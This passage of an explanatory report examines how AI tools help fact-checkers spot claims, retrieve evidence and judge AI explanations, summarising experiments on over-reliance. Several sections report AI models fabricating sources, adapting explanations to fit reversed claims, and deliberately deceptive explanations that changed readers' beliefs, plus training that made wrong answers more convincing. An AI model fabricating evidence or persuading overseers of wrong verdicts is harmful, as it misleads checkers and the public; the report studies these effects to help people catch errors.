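Suppose a false alarm wastes 10 seconds of a checker's time and finding one more good claim is worth an hour of it. The tool should then show any sentence with more than about a 1 in 360 chance (10 ÷ 3,600) of being worth checking. But near the bottom of such a list, a checker would have to read hundreds of useless sentences to find a good one, and few people would keep reading carefully.

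Duke's experience suggests that people give up much sooner. Besides working on Squash, the lab sent journalists a daily email of claims that ClaimBuster had found on cable news and Twitter. Adair and Mark Stencel write in *A lesson in automated journalism* (Nieman Lab, 2020) that the emails were easy to ignore because they looked the same every day and contained many statements that fact-checkers had no use for. One email included a claim by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company, but the local newspaper checked it only after someone at Duke wrote to its fact-checkers personally.

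The lab then hired a student to choose a claim or two from the software's list and write a livelier email about them. PolitiFact checked the claim in the first email. Even so, a Washington Post editor interviewed for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (Juneja and Mitra, 2022) said Duke's alerts had helped find something to check "maybe 10 times in the last few years".

How much harm a missed claim does depends on what the checker would have done without the software. Nobody at Full Fact could read a third of a million sentences a day, so when the software misses one, the newsroom is usually no worse off than before. But a checker could read the whole transcript of the mayor's speech in perhaps twenty minutes, and might well catch claims the software didn't highlight.

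A newsroom can measure how many claims checkers miss because they rely on the highlights, much as it would measure q0, the share of the AI's errors that people get right. It gives some checkers a transcript with highlights and others a plain one, then counts how many claims each group finds among those the software missed. If the group with highlights finds fewer, the tool is causing over-reliance.

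Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, offer some evidence on how people divide this work with AI. They gave 22 people a browser extension and an article about the film industry. Participants could mark claims by hand, have a language model mark the claims that depended on data, or do both. Fifteen started with the AI and seven by hand. One of the fifteen said, "I was lazy, I was reluctant to pick the claims one by one."

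The participants worked with 161 claims, of which the AI had found 88 and people had added 73. Many of the 73 were not data claims, so they don't count as claims the AI missed. Others may have replaced AI marks, because the extension removed an AI mark whenever someone marked an overlapping passage by hand. One participant had to adjust the AI's marks because they covered very long sentences. Most participants did not treat the AI's list as complete. Two investigated only claims the AI had found, four each, while two others who added many by hand ended up with 14 and 15. People also noticed new claims while checking earlier ones and went back to mark them, so some claims missed at this stage can be caught later.

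These participants were university-educated, used AI almost daily and had half an hour for one article. A journalist with many items to review may be less thorough.

### Estimating how many claims the software misses

A fact-checker can't tell from a list of flagged sentences how many others worth checking were missed. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) took claims from ChatGPT's answers to real users and compared two ways of asking a language model which claims were worth checking. In one sample of 100 claims, people judged 64 to be worth checking. The reported rates work out as follows.

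| Method | Flagged | Check-worthy | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 41 | 32 | 9 | 32 |
| More inclusive | 76 | 58 | 18 | 6 |

The first method misses half of the check-worthy claims, while the second misses about one in eleven. Someone who sees only the flagged claims would notice little difference, since 78 percent of the first list and 76 percent of the second are worth checking. The second, more inclusive method finds 26 more check-worthy claims and raises 9 more false alarms, which is a good trade-off for almost any newsroom.

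Joko and colleagues could count the misses because people had judged every claim in the sample. A newsroom can't have people judge everything its software scans, but it can have them read a random sample of the text the software did not flag.

Suppose the software scans 10,000 sentences from a month of council meetings and flags 500, of which checkers judge 200 worth checking. Readers then go through 400 sentences drawn at random from the 9,500 it did not flag and find 4 worth checking. That is 1 percent, which suggests the software missed about 95 claims among the 9,500. It therefore found 200 of an estimated 295 claims worth checking, or about 68 percent.

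An estimate based on only four missed claims is imprecise. The usual 95 percent range for 4 in 400 runs from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent, so the software could have missed from 26 to 241 claims and found from 45 to 88 percent of the good ones. Even if the readers had found none, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 400, or 71 missed claims. Reading four times as many sentences would roughly halve the uncertainty. The newsroom could also reduce it with less reading by sampling more of the sentences that scored just below the cut-off, where most of the misses should be, and fewer of the rest. It would then have to estimate the misses in each group separately before adding them up.

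Readers make mistakes too. Merpert, Furman and colleagues (2017), in *Is That Even Checkable?*, asked 3,357 people which of eight statements in a fictional political speech contained checkable facts, and they were right about 69 percent of the time on average. A short training session improved their results. The two people who independently labelled each claim for Joko and colleagues had only moderate to substantial agreement, with scores of 0.58 and 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

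Because claims worth checking are rare in unflagged text, even a few wrong judgments can badly distort the estimate. If the Harwick readers wrongly pick out 1 percent of the 396 sentences not worth checking, they add about 4 false finds and double the estimated number of misses. It would help to have a second reader judge each sentence and a third settle disagreements. Mixing in some unlabeled flagged sentences would also help, because readers who expect to find nothing may stop looking. Each sentence should come with the text around it, since a sentence like "that is simply not true" means little alone.

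A sample like this covers only what the software reads. The fact-checkers interviewed by Juneja and Mitra had few tools for monitoring private messaging apps or for investigating videos in regional languages. A tool could catch every claim made in Harwick's council chamber and miss a rumour that half the city has seen on WhatsApp.

### Splitting an AI answer into claims

A person who checks a chatbot's answer may also depend on software, such as the assistant that Jain and colleagues built, to pick out the claims. Splitting an answer into claims is claim-spotting on a small scale and can go wrong in the same way.

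Suppose the chatbot repeats the mayor's sentence, and the software lists the claim about ridership but omits the one about fares. The rater checks the listed claim correctly, confirming the 20 percent in the annual report, and marks the whole sentence accurate even though the claim about fares is false.

The choice of method makes a large difference to which claims are found. Joko and colleagues ran two published methods, both using GPT-4.1, on the same 7,587 ChatGPT answers. One produced 31,108 claims, about 4 per answer, and the other 90,797, about 12 per answer. Cutting the same content into smaller pieces could explain only part of the gap, because the first method found no claims at all in 55 percent of the conversations, compared with 21 percent for the second. The extra claims were not mostly trivial, since people judged 64 percent of a sample from the longer list worth checking, compared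 with 40 percent of a sample from the shorter one.

Claims missed in the splitting step add to those missed later. If the splitting step captures 80 percent of the check-worthy claims in an answer and the scoring step flags 90 percent of those, the rater sees only 72 percent. The table above covers only claims that a splitting method had already extracted, so it doesn't count the ones that method missed.

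Splitting can also change a claim. "It was released in 2010" is useless to a checker until someone replaces "it" with "the first iPad", and software that picks the wrong replacement produces a claim the chatbot never made. Dropping words can have the same effect. If fares have risen, "According to the mayor, fares have not risen" can still be a true report of what the mayor said, but without the first four words it is false.

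Claims also appear where a rater may not expect them. Only about a third of users' requests in the WildClaims data asked for information, yet by the most inclusive count, 58 percent of the creative-writing answers contained something worth checking. One user asked for a fake lawsuit, and ChatGPT based it on an Ontario law that does not exist. Whether that matters depends on what the user does with the document, which the software cannot determine.

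The sampling method also works here, and it is easier than with speeches. Raters take a random set of answers, cross out every passage that the list of claims covers, and look for factual statements in what is left. ChatGPT's answers in this dataset averaged about 220 words, which takes a minute or so to read, so a rater can read an answer of that length in full before turning to the list.

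## Finding the evidence

Once a checker has chosen a claim, an assistant can search for documents that show whether it is true. Experiments suggest that people use passages from real sources well, but catch far fewer errors when the assistant tells them what to conclude. Passages help only if the search finds the right ones.

### How an assistant searches

An assistant usually starts by turning the claim into a query. Keyword search looks for passages that contain the query's words. The standard scoring formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for length, so that a long document doesn't rank higher just because it contains more words. Keyword search works well for names and numbers. But if Harwick's council minutes record "an adjustment to the price of a single ticket", a search for "raised", "fares" and "2019" may miss them.

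Vector search compares meanings, as do the tools that match new claims to old fact-checks, so it is more likely to find the minutes but also more likely to return another town's minutes. Many assistants run both searches and merge the results. One common method, reciprocal-rank fusion, scores each passage by adding up 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each list. A passage ranked third in both lists scores 2 ÷ 63, or 0.0317, so it ranks above one that is first in one list and tenth in the other, which scores 0.0307.

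Pavlíček and colleagues tried these methods on all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages. Of 128 claims with known evidence, keyword search alone found everything needed for 86, and keyword and vector search together did so for 111. Vector search alone did about as well as the combination.

Both kinds of search are quick but crude, so many assistants add a reranker, a slower model that reads the claim and each candidate passage together and then ranks the candidates. In the system Pavlíček and colleagues tested, each search returned up to 40 candidates, and the system kept at most eight passages.

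Some claims need a chain of queries. For example, the assistant may have to find out who founded a company before it can search for where that person was born. Pavlíček and colleagues built a version that did this. The model had to support each intermediate answer with a quotation, and a program checked the quotation against the source before the answer went into the next query. This version was 14 to 23 points less accurate than a single search, partly because the small model they used often failed to give a valid reply at one of the many steps.

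### Choosing which passages to show

A passage that is essential to checking a claim can look irrelevant on its own. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the album "Telos" is by a band formed in New York City. One sentence names the band as Forevermore, and another reports that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. The second sentence doesn't mention the album, so a system that scores each sentence separately may rank it low.

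GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, ranked evidence better when it chose each sentence in light of those already chosen. This method put a complete set of evidence as early as possible for 63 percent of claims, compared with 56 percent when the model ranked all the sentences at once. For claims that needed three or more sentences, readers would still often have had to go through unnecessary sentences to reach the last one they needed.

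Alt and colleagues then asked five computer science students to verify 100 claims using two displays. One showed a fixed selection of sentences, and the other showed a ranked list that the students could read until they had seen enough. They reached the right answer on 94 percent of claims with the ranked list and 74 percent with the fixed selection, and read fewer sentences with the list (2.5 on average, against 3.9). They were rarely wrong with either display, and most of the difference came from claims they couldn't decide (5 percent with the list, 23 percent with the fixed selection).

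Five students are too few for a precise estimate, and every claim had evidence somewhere in the list. Still, letting the checker ask for more passages has very little downside, and a fixed selection that omits the decisive passage leaves the checker unable to settle the claim.

### Checking quotations word for word

A language model can misquote a document or invent one. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on Chinese misinformation. They collected 4,891 flawed explanations from eleven models and classed about 35 percent as fabrication. One model accepted a false story that a butcher had killed 12 people in Jilin Province, and cited a police report to confirm it. The police had found that no such case occurred.

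A program can easily catch this kind of invention. The assistant saves every document it retrieves, and the program searches the saved text for each quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and the style of quotation marks. If a quotation leaves words out, the program looks for each piece separately and checks that the pieces appear in order and close together. The assistant shows only the quotations that pass. The police report would have failed because there was no document to match.

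### Fact-checking briefs

Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind of help in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*. They gave online workers 500 claims that professionals had already checked, and a search bar that blocked fact-checking sites. Some workers also got a brief to read first. The brief was either a single Wikipedia passage, the opening paragraphs of the Wikipedia pages on the people and things in the claim, or roughly three questions about the claim with answers from the web.

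The single passage was no better than the search bar alone, while the questions and answers raised accuracy by 10 percent and cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. The reason is visible in a politician's claim that Social Security, the American public pension system, was basically invented at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The single passage described a rival pension plan from 1933, while the question "Who invented social security?" led to a source naming the Wisconsin political scientists who developed the 1934 proposal.

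The briefs also discouraged people from searching. About 45 percent of the workers who received the best briefs, which people had written, never used the search bar, and they were less accurate than those who did. They may already have been less careful, so the briefs may not explain all of the difference. Even so, a checker who takes the brief as complete will miss whatever its questions leave out. Fan and colleagues did not claim that briefs would help professionals, who work very differently.

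### Passages compared with AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared retrieved passages with an AI's conclusions as aids for checking answers. They asked 162 people to check 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest, and a third saw an AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

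Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But we can calculate q1, the share people got right when the AI was right, and q0, the share they got right when the AI was wrong, from each group's accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answers.

| Help | q1 | q0 | Overall accuracy | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 86% | 46 |
| Three passages | 84% | 81% | 83% | 33 |
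| AI explanation | 98% | 41% | 81% | 25 |

People who saw explanations caught about half as many of the wrong answers as people who saw passages, but all three groups reported about the same confidence. The group that saw explanations trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did.

By the break-even formula, people are more accurate overall with explanations than with passages once the AI is right more than about 74 percent of the time. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If people's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers stays the same, those with passages would catch 81 of the errors and wrongly reject about 143 good answers, while those with explanations would catch 41 and wrongly reject about 17. A team that can recheck rejected answers would probably prefer passages, since a false alarm would only take time to recheck.

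People seem to have rejected correct answers that they couldn't fully confirm from the short extracts, since three paragraphs may not contain everything in a list or a summary. They judged these longer answers most accurately with the full article, although the difference from the extracts was not statistically significant.

The explanations in this experiment were also weaker than they could have been. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, though its output sometimes disputed the answer. A more neutral prompt might have done less harm. On the other hand, they excluded people who had mostly not opened the help, so everyday users may be less careful than these participants.

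### Search results and searching for oneself

In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5. The answers were true, subtly wrong or badly wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the third group searched Google themselves.

People rated wrong answers lower when they were given fixed search results or searched for themselves. Badly wrong answers averaged 3.01 without search results, 2.65 with the fixed results and 2.63 when people searched. Subtly wrong answers fell from 3.66 to about 3.4, still above the middle of the scale. True answers stayed at about 4.0 with the fixed results and rose to 4.16 when people searched. Nahar and colleagues found no difference in the quality of the results the two groups saw, and suspect that people discount evidence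 when an AI produces it in support of its own answer.

About 91 percent of the search results contained a correct answer, so this experiment can't show what happens when the sources are bad. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues, who found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it.

Guo, Yang and colleagues compared searching to asking a language model. Their 48 participants, whose education ranged from elementary school to a master's degree, judged 140 Chinese news claims. Half the claims dated from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and half from after. These are the average accuracies across the four education levels.

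| Who judged | Earlier claims | Later claims |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67% | 68% |
| People with web search | 78% | 78% |
| People with GPT-4o | 83% | 78% |
| People with GPT-4o and web search | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-4o alone | 78% | 71% |

GPT-4o helped people more than a search engine did on earlier claims. This advantage almost disappeared on later claims because the model had no knowledge of the events, while web search worked equally well on both. Using GPT-4o and web search together gave the best results at every level of education. Guo, Yang and colleagues had only three people for each kind of help at each level, so differences of a few points mean little. They also didn't report accuracy separately for claims GPT-4o got wrong, so the higher averages could hide over-reliance on the model.

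### Where automatic checkers fail

Pavlíček and colleagues tested machines rather than people using AI assistance, but their results show what evidence a search returns and how easily a reader can misuse it. They checked the same 293 claims against two sets of documents. Two thirds came from tests based on Wikipedia, and the rest were real claims from the web.

The small collections contained only material that annotators had marked as evidence. In them, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system gave the wrong verdict on 78 of the 293 claims. In 34 of those 78 cases, it answered "not enough information" about a claim that the annotators had judged true or false, although the search had found complete evidence for 33 of these claims.

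A better search could not have fixed those 33 verdicts. In 15 of them, the language model did not reach a decision. For example, it did not rule out that a film described as science fiction was a horror film. In the other 18, the system's validation rules overrode the model's verdict. In one case, the word "states" in a claim about Nigeria's states triggered a rule meant for claims about who said what.

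The full collections were all of Wikipedia and, for the real claims, 55 million passages of archived web pages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, almost all of the loss came from claims labelled as having too little evidence. The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections, but only 14 with the full one. The small collections often held nothing on the subject, so "insufficient evidence" was an easy answer. Wikipedia nearly always has something, and the model usually took it as proof one way or the other. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check these verdicts by hand, so some may have been justified.

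For the real claims, only 39 of 99 collections contained every page the annotators had cited, and the search returned all the cited pages for only 6 claims.

Searching longer didn't solve the problem. An agent that chose its own searches made roughly eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one, with no clear gain. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model was small, with 9 billion parameters, and today's leading models may plan their searches much better, but they still can't retrieve a page that isn't in the collection.

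### Why passages mislead less than conclusions

A checker can accept an AI's wrong verdict without doing any work, but has to read a passage to draw a wrong conclusion from it, and may notice while reading that it doesn't settle the claim. Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, which found that automating information gathering usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at noticing errors. Experiments by Si and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues also found less over-reliance when people saw search results without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

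Failed searches are also easier to notice when the assistant returns source passages instead of an explanation. If it returns three paragraphs about bus routes, the checker can see that none of them mentions fares. An explanation written from the same paragraphs might be fluent enough to hide the gap. In the experiment by Alt and colleagues, people who had too little evidence mostly answered that they couldn't decide.

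Passages also come from outside the model. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the same model wrote both the wrong answers and the explanations, which could therefore repeat its mistakes. The paragraphs came from the article and could contradict the answer.

These advantages disappear if nobody reads the passages. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts each judged eight claims. They saw an AI's prediction and its stated certainty, and could open two source documents. Some also got a plain-language explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that people consulted the documents less often when they had an explanation, though they did consult them when the explanation seemed weak. Showing an explanation alongside the evidence may therefore reduce the benefit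 of the evidence.

### How passages can still mislead

**One-sided selection.** Searching with a claim's own words tends to find pages that repeat the claim. A search for "Harwick has not raised bus fares since 2019" may return the mayor's press release and two articles based on it. Language models can have a similar bias. Guo, Yang and colleagues took 200 claims about which GPT-4o had fabricated facts and reversed each one, so that a claim that an event had happened became a claim that it had not. The model changed its explanation to fit the new wording in 57 percent of cases.

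The assistant should therefore also search for the opposite claim and for a neutral question, such as "What has a single bus ticket in Harwick cost each year since 2019?" Turning claims into questions also reduced fabrication in the CANDY test, where only 14 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the reworded claims still contained fabricated facts. A team can test its assistant on claims whose strongest contrary document the team already knows. If that document is among the first three passages for 30 of 50 claims, a checker who stops after three will miss it for the other 20.

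**Quotations out of context.** Checking that a quotation matches its source word for word doesn't catch misleading cuts. Guo, Yang and colleagues found that many models misread the sentence "There is no conclusive evidence that smartphone use causes brain cancer" as support for the claim that it does. An assistant that made this mistake could quote only the last five words, which would still match the source. Showing the whole paragraph with the quotation highlighted makes such cuts easy to spot. The checker also needs to see who is speaking, because minutes often record proposals that the council later rejected.

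**Poor sources.** Participants in *Show me the evidence* tried to guess how reliable the documents were, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. An assistant should show the publisher, author and date beside each passage and link to the original. It should also group passages that share an origin, since ten articles based on one press release are one source. For a claim about fares, the checker can then look for the price list or the minutes, and treat the claim as unproven if every passage originated in the mayor's office.

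**The evidence may not exist yet.** Suppose the mayor announces in January that ridership grew by 20 percent last year, but the transit authority won't publish its figures until April. A search in January will still return related material, perhaps the previous annual report, a forecast and coverage of the announcement, but none of it can settle the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues' system most often gave verdicts that looked unjustified in this situation.

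The assistant can compare the dates its sources cover with the period in the claim. If no source covers that period, it should say so and not present the lack of evidence as evidence against the claim. The checker can then publish that the figure is unconfirmed, note when the official numbers are due, and have the assistant repeat the search once they are released.

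## Showing the checker an AI explanation

An AI explanation is a verdict on a claim with reasons for it, usually in a paragraph of prose. People can read it much faster than the documents it is based on, and it helps them judge claims more accurately when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong, they can do worse than people who had no help.

### Explanations compared with source passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of help on the same set of claims. Eighty paid online workers each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims were hard because people had written them from Wikipedia to fool others.

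The workers were in five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a vector search ranked highest, about 1,900 words. The third saw an explanation that gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw two explanations, one for each side. The fifth saw the same explanation as the third group, together with the paragraphs.

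People were right on 59 percent of claims without help, 73 percent with the passages and 74 percent with the explanation. They were faster with the explanation, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 with the passages. But their results were very different on the 22 percent of claims where gpt-3.5-turbo gave the wrong verdict. In the table, q1 is again the share of claims people got right when the AI was right, and q0 is the share when it was wrong.

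| Help | q1 | q0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation judged the claim correctly 35 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that few noticed a problem. Overall, people who read explanations were less accurate than gpt-3.5-turbo alone, which was right on 78 percent of claims. A newsroom that used people this way to catch the AI's errors would have lost accuracy and still missed about two thirds of the errors.

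### How accurate the AI has to be

Compared with passages, explanations raised checkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, explanations give better overall accuracy than passages only if the AI is right on more than about 70 percent of claims (0.19 ÷ 0.27). The experiment by Irons and colleagues gave a similar figure, 74 percent.

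This estimate is rough because each group had 16 people. The break-even accuracy would be 83 percent if the true gain were 4 points and 54 percent if the gain were 16 points. The participants' scores varied enough that either gain is possible.

The AI's accuracy also depended on whether the search found all the necessary evidence. The explanation was right on 80 percent of claims when the ten paragraphs contained all of it, but on only 68 percent when some was missing, slightly below the break-even point. A newsroom that knows only its assistant's average accuracy could therefore be showing explanations for a type of claim on which passages would work better.

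Current models would probably get far more than 70 percent of these claims right, which would favour explanations if q1 and q0 stayed fixed as the AI improved, as the formula assumes. But a better model may also write more convincing mistakes.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this. Seven models answered questions in mathematics and general knowledge, and other AI models judged whether each answer was right after reading the reasons given for it. The most accurate of the seven tended to give reasons that were among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the difference came mainly from the wrong answers.

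Zhu and colleagues also followed a small model through its training. At one stage, seeing the reasons led the AI raters to reject 72 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted when shown no reasons. This fell to 60 percent after the next stage, which trained the model to give the kind of answer that raters prefer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training made every answer more fluent, including the wrong ones.

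Most of this evidence comes from AI raters. In a small test with 19 students and 40 mathematics problems, the students judged 84 percent of answers correctly without seeing the AI's reasons and 81 percent with them. The difference is too small to mean much, but the reasons didn't help.

If more convincing errors reduced q0 for explanations from 35 to 20 percent and nothing else changed, the break-even accuracy would rise from 70 to 81 percent. A team that changes its model should therefore measure q0 again, even if the new model is more accurate.

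### Arguing both sides

Si and colleagues hoped that people would think harder if they saw an argument for each side, much as in a single round of debate between AI systems. When the ordinary explanation was wrong, people judged 56 percent of claims correctly with two-sided explanations, compared with 35 percent with the ordinary one. But when the ordinary explanation was right, their accuracy fell from 87 to 73 percent with two-sided explanations, because they no longer had a verdict to follow and sometimes chose the wrong side.

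One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for career wins. The supporting explanation put him third, the opposing one put him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Nothing in either explanation showed which number was right, though someone with the source could have settled it in seconds.

In their comments, people most often said they compared how convincing the two sides were (42 percent). Another 27 percent pointed out that both sides reached the same answer. This happened because gpt-3.5-turbo sometimes could not argue for a falsehood and instead gave the facts that refuted it. A stronger model could probably make a good case for either side, which would remove this useful clue.

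Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided explanations on people who could not check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong.

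| Shown with the answer | q1 | q0 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Explanation for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Explanation for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The full reasoning trace and the one-sided explanation made people much more willing to accept right answers, and slightly more willing to accept wrong ones. Only the two-sided explanation noticeably raised the share of wrong answers they rejected. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations could be due to chance. But the pattern matches the earlier experiment.

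In both experiments, the break-even point between one-sided and two-sided explanations was an AI accuracy of about 60 percent. Above that, checkers are more accurate overall with one-sided explanations but catch more of the AI's errors with two-sided ones. A newsroom with an accurate AI might therefore choose two-sided explanations if publishing a wrong verdict would be much worse than spending extra time on a right one. But two-sided explanations add little if the newsroom has good source passages to show checkers. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, checkers caught no more errors with two-sided explanations than with passages, and possibly did worse when the AI was right.

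### Explanations with the evidence attached

An assistant can also show the explanation alongside the source passages, so that people can check one against the other. Si and colleagues found no clear benefit from this. When the AI was wrong, people who had both judged 43 percent of claims correctly, compared with 54 percent for those who had only the passages, though the difference was not statistically significant. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation didn't save them time either. When they overruled a wrong explanation, they usually cited something in the passages as the reason.

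*Show me the evidence* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 208 people. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation and all four combinations of right or wrong AI advice and high or low AI certainty. Everyone could open the evidence in the same window.

Some people saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, which showed how the evidence supported it. Others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed where the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim and how this affected its certainty. The rest saw only the verdict and a percentage. People then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

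| Explanation | Used right advice | Used wrong advice | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people followed the AI. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing, although the researchers had expected these to work best. One such explanation, for a claim about the energy needed to build windmills, was that the words "expended to" matched "invested in building" and that this match lowered the AI's certainty.

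People with an explanation read less of the evidence but accepted wrong advice about as often as those without one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that people often seemed to use the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Because everyone had the evidence, the experiment can't show how much access to it helped. People also lost nothing by choosing more research, whereas a fact-checker with a deadline would lose time. The researchers chose this question after trial sessions in which they asked people whether each claim was true. In those sessions, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI.

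The two experiments may have had different results because their explanations took different amounts of work to check. Si and colleagues gave people ten paragraphs, and people had to click to see any but the first in full. *Show me the evidence* gave people two documents, and its explanations referred to particular parts of them.

Links to outside pages take more effort, and fewer people use them. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. According to *Show me the evidence*, people in that experiment opened a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time, and the researchers had chosen accurate sources. Links to bad sources might falsely reassure people who don't open them.

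### Why people accept a wrong explanation

Some of the harm comes from the verdict in the explanation, since a wrong verdict misleads people even without reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the verdict from the effect of the reasons. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

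A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the label accounted for about 70 percent of each combined effect.

Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already leaned towards the right answer had less room to change their ratings when an honest explanation agreed with them. The wrong explanations were unusually good, because Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write several for each headline and kept the best. An assistant that makes an honest mistake may be less persuasive, although current models write much better than GPT-3 did.

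An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also covered trivia. In one example, it treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation reached the correct answer. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

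A well-written explanation gives readers few signs that anything is wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when people correctly rejected a wrong explanation shown without passages, 41 percent of the time they did so because it contradicted itself. A model whose verdicts matched its reasons would have fooled more people. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed both. One participant wrote, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

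Danry and colleagues similarly found that people were less likely to believe a false headline when the AI's explanation, even if true, would not have proved its verdict. Readers can therefore catch some bad reasoning, but a valid argument from a false claim is harder to catch because they need to know or look up the facts. In the 2024 version, people who thought they knew a headline's topic well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a wrong explanation.

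Si and colleagues found that people often accepted an explanation because it looked convincing, especially if it quoted the retrieved passages. They did this even when the quotation was wrong or didn't support the conclusion.

Highlighting can have a similar effect. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. They then showed 63 students answers to arithmetic and reading questions, either with coloured highlights or as the same text without them. The students had up to two minutes per answer to decide whether it was right.

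| Answer shown | q1 | q0 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 79% | 72% | 62 |
| With highlights | 84% | 55% | 47 |

Students who saw the highlights accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. They accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 percent without highlights. By the break-even formula, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time. The students' scores varied so much that the increase in accepted right answers could be due to chance, but the increase in accepted wrong answers probably isn't.

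The highlights may have misled people because they showed only that the answer used facts from the question. An answer can copy every number correctly and then multiply where it should add. A student who saw the numbers match may have thought the whole answer had been checked.

**The effort of checking.** Many people in the experiment by Si and colleagues said they trusted the explanation because they knew nothing about the topic. They could have looked for contradictions, but they had no quick way to check the facts, and accepting the explanation took no further effort.

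### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is not inevitable. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. A simple version of this argument can be written as a formula. Suppose a checker thinks the AI is right with probability a, a check would reveal an error with probability d, and an error that gets through costs L. Checking is worth its cost, c, if

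c < (1 − a)·d·L

Checkers have good reason to check less as the AI improves, unless checking becomes easier or errors become more serious. If a check catches half of the AI's errors and a missed error takes 20 minutes to fix, it is worth spending up to 2 minutes on a check when the checker thinks the AI is right 80 percent of the time, but only up to 30 seconds when the checker thinks it is right 95 percent of the time.

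An explanation can change this calculation in either direction. A fluent explanation that is hard to verify raises the checker's estimate of a, so checking seems less worthwhile. An explanation that leads straight to the decisive fact lowers c and raises d, which gives the checker more reason to check.

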